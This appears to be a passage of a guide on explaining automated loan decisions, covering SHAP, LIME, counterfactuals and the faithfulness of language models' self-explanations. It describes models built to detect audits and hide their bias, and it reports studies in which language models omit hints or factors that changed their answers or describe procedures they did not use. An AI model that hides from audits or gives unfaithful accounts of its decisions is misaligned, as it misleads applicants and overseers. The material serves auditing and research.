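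The problem is worse for photographs, because a change too small for a person to see can flip a model's answer. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable for images. With loan data in a table, an applicant can at least understand the proposed changes.

### Two equally short answers

The suggested distance does not suit the invented loan. If fewer than half of all applicants have a mark, its median absolute deviation is zero, and nobody can divide by zero. We can simply count the marks that change. To look for the shortest answer, we start with one change and then try two:

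| Marks removed | New score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Short time at address | 30 | Refusal |
| Low income | 41 | Refusal |
| Missed payment | 46 | Refusal |
| Low income, short time at address | 45 | Refusal |
| Missed payment, short time at address | 50 | Approval |
| Missed payment, low income | 56 | Approval |

No single change would reverse the lender's decision, but either of two pairs of changes would. If the lender tells the applicant about only one pair, she will not learn about a factor that also counted against her.

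The attributions do not help to choose between them. Compared with an applicant with no marks, low income counted about three times as much as the address (12.5 points against 4). But without the missed payment, the applicant is exactly 4 points short, so removing either mark is enough.

The answer about her address is probably more useful to her, since she only has to stay where she is, while a higher income may be out of reach. But it brings her only to 50 points, so she would fall short if the lender raised its threshold. A higher income would give her a margin of six points. She might also be about to start a better-paid job in another town, which would make the advice to stay at her address useless. The lender doesn't know her plans, so it is best to give her both answers, as its earlier letter did. Wachter and her co-authors also think several different counterfactuals will often be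 more informative than the single closest one.

With hundreds of inputs, there may be thousands of short answers, and someone has to select a few. A designer can do this by having the distance measure count some changes as larger than others. In effect, the designer is deciding how hard it is for people to earn more or stay in one place. An ethics board has at least as much to contribute to that decision as an engineer.

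### Changes a person cannot make

The applicant cannot undo the missed payment, which appears in both answers, and neither answer tells her when the lender will stop counting it.

Górski distinguishes a counterfactual explanation, which names any difference that would have reversed the decision, from *actionable recourse*, which names something the person can do. He gives the example of a 55-year-old whom a bank would have approved at 50 or younger. The applicant cannot get younger, but might be able to get the loan by cancelling some credit cards.

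A designer could forbid the software to suggest changes to age, sex or race. This makes the advice more practical but hides information the applicant would need to complain. For example, if a man would have got a loan had he been younger, knowing this won't help him reapply, but it could greatly help his lawyer challenge the decision. An organisation should therefore run two searches, one over the inputs a person can change and one over all inputs, and make both results available.

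Even the full search cannot show that a decision was free of discrimination. In the experiment with law students, the best counterfactuals for two black students changed their race to white. Those for three white students changed only exam scores, although the same network had assessed all five. A white student who saw only his own counterfactual could not have told that race mattered. Wachter and her co-authors conclude that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the person's result depended on race, but that no conclusion can be drawn when race is unchanged. They expect statistics on large numbers of decisions to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do.

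Each search also treats inputs as if they could change independently. A person who earns more may have changed jobs, which can affect other inputs, and a table of past applicants does not show how. A counterfactual that is true of the model may therefore wrongly predict the applicant's score next year.

### Methods that disagree

Many organisations run more than one explanation method and hope that the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

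The team then measured disagreement on four datasets. Two were tables: the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. Of the other two, one contained news articles and the other photographs. The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply a neural network's output rises or falls as an input changes slightly.

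They used six measures of agreement. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the most important inputs that two explanations have in common. The refused applicant's top two marks are missed payment and low income with the no-marks reference, but missed payment and address with the low-income reference. One of the two matches, so feature agreement is 0.5. Stricter measures also require matching inputs to have the same rank, or to push the output in the same direction.

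For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, perhaps because it has more inputs. They disagreed even more on text, where fewer than one in ten of the top words matched in rank for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a feature agreement of 0.95, but two of the gradient methods had almost no correlation when they ranked single pixels.

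To see how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the time it was offered and one gradient method only 7 percent of the time. Some preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was newer, and others because the result matched their intuition, though intuition can show only that an explanation is plausible.

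The paper's best-known figure is that 86 percent of responses showed practitioners using arbitrary rules of thumb or not knowing how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from the 14 participants who said they had met the problem in their own work, 12 of whom gave such answers. It illustrates the problem but can't be used to estimate how common such answers would be across the profession. The measurements on the four datasets are stronger evidence.

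Explanations can disagree without any of the methods being faulty. The two SHAP results for the loan differ because they use different references, and both are correct. A lawyer who receives conflicting explanations should first ask what comparison each one makes. If they make the same comparison and still conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

These experiments date from 2022, and researchers have since tried to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it, and lets the developer choose how much agreement to aim for. This could spare staff some confusion, but the explanations may not be more faithful, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

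### Models built to hide their bias

A dishonest owner can go further and deliberately build a model that produces misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that could distinguish the artificial cases from the real ones.

Each of their models had three parts. One made discriminatory decisions, another made harmless-looking decisions, and a detector chose between them. The researchers trained the detector on real records and artificial ones like those LIME or SHAP produces. The model then discriminated when a case looked real and made harmless-looking decisions when the case looked like part of a test.

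On German Credit, the discriminatory part used only the applicant's gender, and the harmless part used the size of the loan instalments relative to income. LIME ranked the harmless input as the most important for 91 percent of the applicants in the test set, and SHAP was misled for 85 percent. On COMPAS, where the discriminatory part used only race, the researchers fooled LIME every time and SHAP for 84 percent of defendants. With two harmless inputs instead of one, they fooled SHAP less often, because its contributions must add up and it tends to spread them over several inputs.

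On German Credit, a model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the openly discriminatory model for only 80 percent of applicants, because its detector misclassified some real applicants as test cases. Models built to fool LIME matched the discriminatory model's decisions every time, but they did not fool SHAP. The attack worked only when the detector was fairly accurate. An auditor can make deception harder by not announcing the explanation method in advance.

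Slack and colleagues conclude that such explanations are not enough to find discrimination in sensitive applications. But an auditor who instead compared approval rates for men and women among real applicants would catch this model immediately, because it has to discriminate against real people to serve its purpose.

The attack is seven years old and targeted the software of its time. Researchers are still working on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025), a paper on foiling such attacks, still uses the 2019 COMPAS results as its reference point. A lender's lawyer should not assume that the current version of either method is safe just because it is newer.

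### The owner's freedom to choose

A lender does not need to build a deceptive model to mislead people. It can pick the explanation it likes best. All of these statements about the applicant's refusal are true:

- Compared with someone who has no marks, she lost 12.5 of her 34 points because of her income.
- Compared with someone whose only mark is a low income, she lost nothing because of her income.
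- If we divide up the refusal itself instead of the score, the missed payment accounts for two thirds of it, and her income and her address for one sixth each.
- She would have got the loan with a clean payment record and two years at her address.

The third statement comes from applying the Shapley formula to the decision instead of the points, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The address now counts as much as income because, for an applicant without a missed payment, each can change an approval to a refusal when the other is present. If customers accused the lender of treating poor people harshly, it could avoid mentioning income by sending them the second or fourth statement.

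Sebastian Bordt and colleagues made a general argument of this kind in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). A lender and an applicant it refuses have opposing interests. The lender usually chooses the explanation method and its settings, and the applicant can't check that choice against a single correct explanation, because a complex model doesn't have one. They concluded that post-hoc explanations cannot provide the transparency that the law is meant to achieve.

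That conclusion is too strong for counterfactual statements, which anyone with access to the model can test by running the altered application. It is persuasive for attributions, because an outsider may be able to recalculate every number and still not know why the lender used that reference. The lender can reduce the suspicion by fixing its method and reference before any complaint arrives, using them for every applicant, and stating the reference in each explanation. A regulator can also demand the results for a reference it chooses.

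The lender has less discretion with the points table for its original formula, because the table lists the five extra points on a separate line and nobody has to decide how to divide them.

### How the methods score against the AI Act

An organisation that must explain decisions under the EU's AI Act still needs a way to choose among these methods. In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues rated ten of them for this purpose. They started from 30 surveys, which together covered more than 100 methods, and kept the methods that at least ten surveys cited.

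The team scored each method from 1 to 5 on five properties. An explanation should name only inputs that influenced the output (no false positives) and should not miss any that did (no false negatives). It should also stay much the same for similar cases (stability), be hard to manipulate (adversarial robustness) and be short (sparsity). A legal expert on the team then worked out which properties each article requires. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, the team treated every property as mandatory except adversarial robustness, which it gave half weight.

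The overall score is the average of faithfulness (the two kinds of error), robustness (stability and resistance to manipulation), and sparsity. The table shows four of the ten methods. Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always gives the same decision, and DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals at once. The totals for LIME and DiCE come from applying the team's formula to its marks.

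| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Sparsity | Article 86 score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for the instructions that the maker of a high-risk system must give its users (0.84) and for the technical documentation (0.76). LIME, Anchors and DiCE were not eligible for the documentation because they explain single decisions, and the documentation has to describe the system in general.

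Sovrano and his co-authors warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The scores are judgements based on published studies, not new measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers changed every one after checking the literature. The scores are meaningful only for comparing the methods in this group. SHAP's 4 for resistance to manipulation means that it does better than LIME, although Slack found that a purpose-built model hid gender from SHAP for 85 percent of loan applicants. SHAP's two 5s apply to exact Shapley values, and the estimates that most organisations use may be less faithful.

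The team varied its legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the ranking barely changed. This does not test the marks, which matter more. None of the properties covers the choice of reference, so a lender could use the top-rated method, calculate it exactly and still send the applicant a table that shows her income contributing nothing.

For Article 86, the paper suggests using a highly faithful method such as SHAP as the base, then adding counterfactuals or simple rules for readers who need something shorter. In the loan example, the explanation would have to show both parts together and state how they compare. Otherwise, an applicant who sees "address: −4" next to advice to stay at her address for two years will wonder why four points out of 34 should decide the outcome.

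## Asking a language model to explain its own decision, and testing the answer

Suppose the lender now lets a language model decide. The model reads each application, approves or refuses it, and writes a reason:

> We refused your application because of your missed payment and your low income.

This is a *self-explanation*, a language model's account in words of why it gave an answer. It costs the lender almost nothing, and an applicant can read it without help, which is seldom true of a table of SHAP values. But it may be false, and staff no longer have a formula to compare it with, so they have to test it by changing applications and seeing whether the decision and the stated reason change.

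### How a language model produces an explanation

Researchers first got models to explain their answers by training them on explanations that people had written. In 2018, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each with a person's explanation of why the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A model trained on these explanations learns to write what a person would have written, but they contain nothing about how the model itself chooses an answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, point out that if people and models solve a task in different ways, imitated explanations may reveal little about the model.

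Most models today don't need such examples. Their developers have trained them to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a reason. The model can give its reason before or after the answer. Researchers call the reasoning a model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*. Developers use rewards during training to make *reasoning models* write long chains of thought, and these models lead the rankings in mathematics, science and programming.

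In either position, the explanation is more generated text. A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely next word to the text so far. If a user asks for a reason after the answer, that text contains the application, the word "refused" and the question, and the model adds words that fit. The model can do this without the computation that produced the decision. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) copy a model's decision into a fresh prompt and have the model explain it there. The model could have explained a loan officer's decision in the same way. In an ordinary conversation, some information from the earlier computation can affect the later words, but nothing in the procedure makes the model report it.

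A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the chain of thought. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate such a test with the product 1 × 2 × 3. If someone changes the chain of thought to say that the product is 8 and the model still answers 6, the answer did not depend on that step.

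A chain of thought can determine the answer and still leave out something important. Siegel and colleagues therefore distinguish *causal faithfulness*, which means that the answer depends on the reasoning text, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which means that the text describes what drove the answer. Suppose an applicant's name makes the model write at length about her debts, and that text leads to a refusal. The text has causal faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness, because it led to the refusal without mentioning the name.

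### The sum of 36 and 59

Researchers could compare a model's explanation with its computation in one simple case. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

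The researchers traced the computation with a method that breaks a model's internal activity into parts with recognisable meanings. They found two calculations running in parallel, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

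The part of the model that represents "6 plus 9" is also active when the model works out the year in certain journal citations. To confirm that the model uses the memorised fact, the researchers replaced this part with the one for "9 plus 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding last digits.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason for the mismatch. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but it has to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. The same could happen with loans, because a model trained on thousands of refusal letters can write a convincing one regardless of why it refused the application.

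A chain of thought can be just as misleading. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. They also told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine it had calculated. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning led to those. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever answer they suggested.

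These cases are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then captured only part of what the model did. The addition case shows that a fluent, plausible explanation can describe a procedure the model didn't use, but we can't infer from it how often this happens.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Anthropic's researchers took a few hours to trace a model's computation, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Most researchers therefore test explanations without looking inside the model. They plant a hint in a question, check whether the model switches to the answer the hint favours, and then see whether it mentions the hint.

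In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested language models' explanations of their own answers. In some prompts they arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always A, and in others they suggested an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that such features systematically changed the models' answers, although the chains of thought did not mention them.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether two reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When further training made the models exploit hints more often, they mentioned the hints in fewer than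 2 percent of cases.

Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, some of them released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were text, and the sixth only changed the order of the options. The text hints moved an answer to the wrong option 10,276 times. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

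Young used two methods to decide whether a model had acknowledged a hint. In one, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method searched for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The results differ considerably:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
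|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor. A chain of thought can mention her opinion and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge assessing whether the reasoning depended on her opinion may not. Anyone who quotes such a percentage should also say what counted as an acknowledgement.

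According to Claude Sonnet 4, models were least likely to acknowledge their own earlier answers or an expert's opinion. A loan file often contains similar material, such as a note that the lender refused the applicant last year or a branch manager's comment. A reviewer should test these notes as well as the applicant's finances.

Young reports a faithfulness rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A model therefore has no single faithfulness rate that a supplier could quote. Young also describes an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time.

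A reader of the final answer may see even less. A search found telltale words in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that the final answers had little room for reasons, because the prompt asked the models to select one answer. In either case, a lender should store the chain of thought with each decision, because it is more likely than the final answer to show what influenced the decision, though it may also be incomplete.

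### Loan applications that differ in one respect

Answering multiple-choice questions with planted hints is quite different from making lending decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as loan officers, recruiters and admissions officers. For loans, they used 2,500 invented applications with financial and personal details.

The researchers first had a language model read a few applications and suggest factors that might affect a decision. For each factor, software wrote two versions of an application, one that made the factor prominent and one that removed it. They then compared the decisions. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decisions differed.

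In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Both discussed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, which was the same in both versions. The explanation for the refusal described the ratio as decisive, while the explanation for the approval described it as a concern outweighed by his good credit. Each explanation would have seemed reasonable to someone who saw only that application.

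Across all the applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. Five of the seven models slightly favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. Most applicants would get the same decision without these shifts. But when a shift determines whether someone gets a loan, a letter that mentions only debt omits the factor that made the difference, and American credit rules do not allow a lender to omit a principal reason.

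One weakness in the evidence is that some of the software-written variations may have changed more than the intended factor, although a quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate factors. Another is that the method can find only factors that the first language model proposes. To test the method, the researchers gave a model 40 secret preferences, and the method found 85 percent of them. It also correctly excluded every preference that they had told the model to state openly.

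A factor can count as mentioned even if the model denies using it. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote that demographic details were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the researchers counted this as a mention. If such a detail did change the decision, the explanation would be false rather than incomplete, and this method would not detect the falsehood. A reviewer should therefore record denials separately.

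All seven models date from 2025, and Young's experiment includes no models released after early 2026. A lender that uses a newer model can't rely on these percentages and should test that model.

### A test that a reviewer can commission

A lawyer or an ethics board can ask for the same kind of test without understanding how the model works. The people who run it need access to the model, a set of realistic applications and a list of factors. The list should include factors that ought to count, factors that must not count, and some that seem irrelevant. They would proceed as follows:

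1. Take an application and change one factor, for example by adding a missed payment or a sentence about religion. Have a person check that nothing else has changed.
2. Give the original and the edited version to the model in separate conversations, with the same instructions, and record each decision and explanation.
3. Mark the factor as influential if the two decisions differ.
4. Mark it as mentioned if the explanation of the edited version gives it as a reason. Whoever does this should not know whether the decision changed.
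5. Repeat this for many applications and factors, and count how often influence and mention occur together.

A language model may give two different answers to the same application, and this random variation can spoil the result. Siegel and colleagues avoid it by using a setting that makes the model always pick the most likely next word. If the lender's system doesn't use that setting in daily work, the testers should run each version of the application several times and compare how often the model refuses each one.

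The list needs to include irrelevant factors because models can react to details that no person would suspect. Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model gave a 99.8 percent probability that the description leaves this open. After the researchers inserted the word "greyish" before "building", it gave a 93.8 percent probability that he is outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and did not mention "greyish".

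### Phi-CCT

Planted-hint studies usually report the share of influential factors that the model mentions. A model could score 100 percent by repeating the whole application in every explanation, but the applicant would not learn which factors mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) proposed instead measuring the correlation between how much a factor influences the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. To score well, a model must then mention influential factors more often than others.

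Siegel and colleagues simplified this measure and called the result *Phi-CCT*, short for "phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test". It is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each edited case, whether the edit changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose the lender's reviewer tests 200 edited applications and gets these counts:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
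|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not influential | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

If we call the four counts a, b, c and d, reading from left to right and top to bottom, the correlation is

Phi-CCT = (a × d − b × c) / √[(a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d)]

Here this gives

(30 × 120 − 20 × 30) / √(50 × 150 × 60 × 140) = 3,000 / 7,937 ≈ 0.38

A score of 1 means the model mentions every influential factor and no others. A score of 0 means it mentions influential factors as often as other factors, and a negative score means it mentions them less often.

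The model mentioned 60 percent of the influential factors, which sounds better than 0.38, but it also mentioned 30 factors that made no difference. A factor that an explanation names therefore has only a 50 percent chance of having changed the decision (30 out of 60), while a factor it leaves out still has a 14 percent chance (20 out of 140). Without the explanations, the chance would be 25 percent for every factor, so they contain some information, but not enough for a lawyer to rely on any single explanation.

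The next table shows how other ways of explaining the same 200 decisions would score:

| Way of explaining | Influential, mentioned | Influential, not mentioned | Not influential, mentioned | Neither | Share of influential factors mentioned | Phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's model | 30 | 20 | 30 | 120 | 60% | 0.38 |
| Mention 80% of factors at random | 40 | 10 | 120 | 30 | 80% | 0 |
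| Mention every factor | 50 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Mention no factor | 0 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 0% | 0 |
| Mention exactly the influential factors | 50 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 100% | 1 |

If the model mentions 80 percent of factors at random, a × d and b × c are both 1,200, so they cancel out. If it mentions every factor or none, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, because mentions don't vary and so can't be correlated with influence. Cheah and colleagues score both cases as zero. A model therefore can't earn credit by mentioning everything, which would get a perfect score on the simpler measure.

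### Reading the score

The same model can get a different score if the reviewer chooses different edits. In the example, the model mentions 60 percent of influential factors and 20 percent of the others. If these rates stayed the same but only 10 of the 200 edits were influential, Phi-CCT would fall to about 0.21. With 100 influential edits, it would rise to about 0.41. Influential edits can be very rare. On one set of questions, Siegel and colleagues found that only 1.4 percent of the words they inserted changed the answer of the model they tested. When influential edits are this rare, unnecessary mentions lower Phi-CCT sharply, so brief explanations tend to score higher.

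To avoid this, they also propose a score that depends only on the two rates. They ask the model for explanations of different lengths, because longer ones mention more influential factors and more non-influential ones, and measure how well the model separates the two at each length. The score runs from 0.5 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. With explanations of only one length, the lender's model would score (1 + 0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.7. A reviewer should ask for the four counts as well as any score, because anyone can calculate either measure from them.

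Changing one factor at a time can also make a faithful explanation look wrong. Suppose the language model decides exactly as the old formula did. For the applicant with all three marks, no single change turns the refusal into an approval, so none of her marks would count as influential in the test. The explanation at the start of this section names her missed payment and her low income, and both would count as mentions without influence, even though removing the missed payment would raise her score from 26 to 46.

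The older measure in *The Probabilities Also Matter* handles this better because it uses the change in the model's probabilities, not just whether the decision changed. If removing the missed payment lowered the probability of refusal from 95 to 55 percent, the measured influence would be 0.4, even though the model would still refuse. Suppliers do not always reveal these probabilities, but a reviewer without them can change two factors at once or choose applicants close to the border between approval and refusal.

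Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that within each family the larger and more capable ones were more faithful on all their measures. Young found almost no relationship between size and acknowledgement across 12 models from different families. Both results can be true because the studies used different tests and a model's family and training can outweigh its size. Siegel and colleagues also warn that they used ordinary common-sense questions, where a faithful reason is usually an acceptable one. Good scores on such questions don't show that a model would give a faithful reason its owner does not want to read, such as that it rejected people because of their names.

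On two smaller models that Cheah and colleagues tested, Phi-CCT was near zero before they trained the models to give more faithful explanations.

### Whether the test measures faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank object that all of these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether its explanations are faithful, because the tests only change the model's input and compare its outputs. A model might use one part of its network to decide and a separate part to write explanations, and still produce an explanation that matches its decision. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They compared existing tests on 11 models and five tasks and found that the tests gave different results for the same models and data.

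They also question whether an unmentioned hint always counts against a model. We should not expect a model to mention a hint if it doesn't recognise that the hint influenced it. This may excuse the model, but the applicant still receives an incomplete explanation.

Cheah and colleagues accept that they cannot observe the process directly, so they use visible influence as a substitute. The edit is the only deliberate difference between the two versions of an application. If the decision changes, and random variation is not the reason, the edit caused the change, whatever happened inside the model. An explanation that omits the edited factor has therefore left out a cause of the decision, and the objection does not invalidate that finding. A reviewer who finds 20 influential factors that the model did not mention has found 20 faulty explanations, but finding none would not prove that the explanations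 are faithful.

The objection matters most when an explanation describes steps. Changing the input is a good way to check a claim about an input, such as "Your missed payment counted against you." But "I added 6 and 9 and carried the 1" describes a procedure. It would pass the test because it mentions both numbers and changing either one changes the sum, even though the model used a different procedure. Testing inputs can therefore support the part of an explanation that says which data counted, but not the account of the procedure that the Court of Justice also requires. To check the steps, researchers need to read the model's internal state, which is much harder.

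Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that comes somewhat closer to the model's workings. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. The score would be low if the missed payment contributed most to the refusal but the applicant's income contributed most to the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank do not claim that a high score would prove the explanation faithful.

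### The Dutch authority's view of self-explanations

According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority says in its draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions that asking a language model to explain itself does not produce a valid explanation under the GDPR. The authority's reason is that the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. In its example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. The authority points out that this explanation describes the answer and not the system.

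The statement about 9 would be just as true if the model had looked up the answer, guessed it or copied it from the user. It justifies the answer without explaining how the model reached it. "Your income leaves little room for repayments" can justify a refusal in the same way, and the experiments with loan applications show that a model can give a similar reason when another factor changed its decision.

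The authority's reason is less convincing than its example. A model doesn't have to inspect its parameters to name the factors that influenced it, just as a loan officer doesn't have to inspect her neurons. In Young's experiment, the best model acknowledged nearly 90% of the hints that changed its answers. Some self-explanations are faithful, but a reader cannot tell which ones.

The authority also cannot reject self-explanations on the ground that the attributions it accepts, such as SHAP values, are more faithful. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) compared attributions of this kind with the passages of input that language models picked out as important. The self-explanations did not generally track the models' internal activity, but the attributions were no more faithful. The paper suggests that the self-explanations did well because they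 resembled human judgement. If so, they would be least reliable where a model decides differently from people, which is where an applicant most needs a true account.

A better argument for the authority's position is that an auditor with access to the model can recalculate its SHAP values, whereas a self-explanation is only a statement, with no such calculation to repeat. A lender that forwards this statement unchecked does not know whether it has told the applicant what it actually did with their data, as the GDPR requires. On this argument, the authority is right that asking the model is not enough, but its rule should still allow lenders to use self-explanations they have checked.

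For example, the lender could ask the model what changes to the application would have led to an approval, and then run the changed application through the model. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* found that such counterfactual answers could be highly faithful when models judged whether a text was positive or negative. Arcuschin and colleagues cite later work in which models often changed too much or too little, so staff would have to check every answer.

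Suppose again that the model decides as the old formula did, and that its explanation to the applicant is that she would have got the loan with a clean payment record and a higher income. Staff run her application with those two changes, and the model approves it. They then test the factor missing from the explanation, and find that a clean payment record and two years at her address would also have been enough. The lender can put both statements in its letter, because staff have checked them.

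## Training a model to explain itself truthfully

If a model wrote better explanations of itself, staff who check them by rerunning applications would have less to correct. Developers often improve a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples of what it should do. Examples written by people only teach a model to explain as people would, so it needs examples based on its own behaviour to become more faithful. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn more from these examples than an outsider can.

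### Privileged access

A person can notice that she is thinking about her sick grandmother when nobody watching her could tell. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. A language model would have it if it could describe its own workings better than an equally capable model given the same evidence. If models have privileged access, the lender should ask the model that made the decision to explain it. Otherwise, another model given enough of its decisions could explain them just as well.

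In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own answers. A typical question gave the model a prompt and asked what the second letter of its answer would be. The researchers then checked the prediction by running the prompt in a separate conversation. Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

The researchers next fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 percent of the time, and training it on more examples did not raise this above about 35 percent. When the researchers reversed the models' roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4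 percent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour correctly 36.6 percent of the time.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of questions about itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

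Their proposed explanation is that a model partly works out what it would answer and then identifies the requested property. This would also explain why the models could not predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story. But the advantage disappeared on a task that matters more for explanations, predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, for example if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent.

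Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied something closer to a loan decision. Their models had learned to weight attributes in particular ways when making a choice, and could report these weights accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, including for complex decisions that the models had not learned through fine-tuning. A lender's model with this ability could report how much a missed payment counts. Accurate reports are useful whether or not the model has privileged access. They don't prove that it does, because an outsider could also estimate the weights from enough decisions.

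Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) make the case against privileged access in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them. In one experiment, they used pairs of sentences with a single difference that made one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. They measured each model's preference both by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two sentences and by asking it which was better English.

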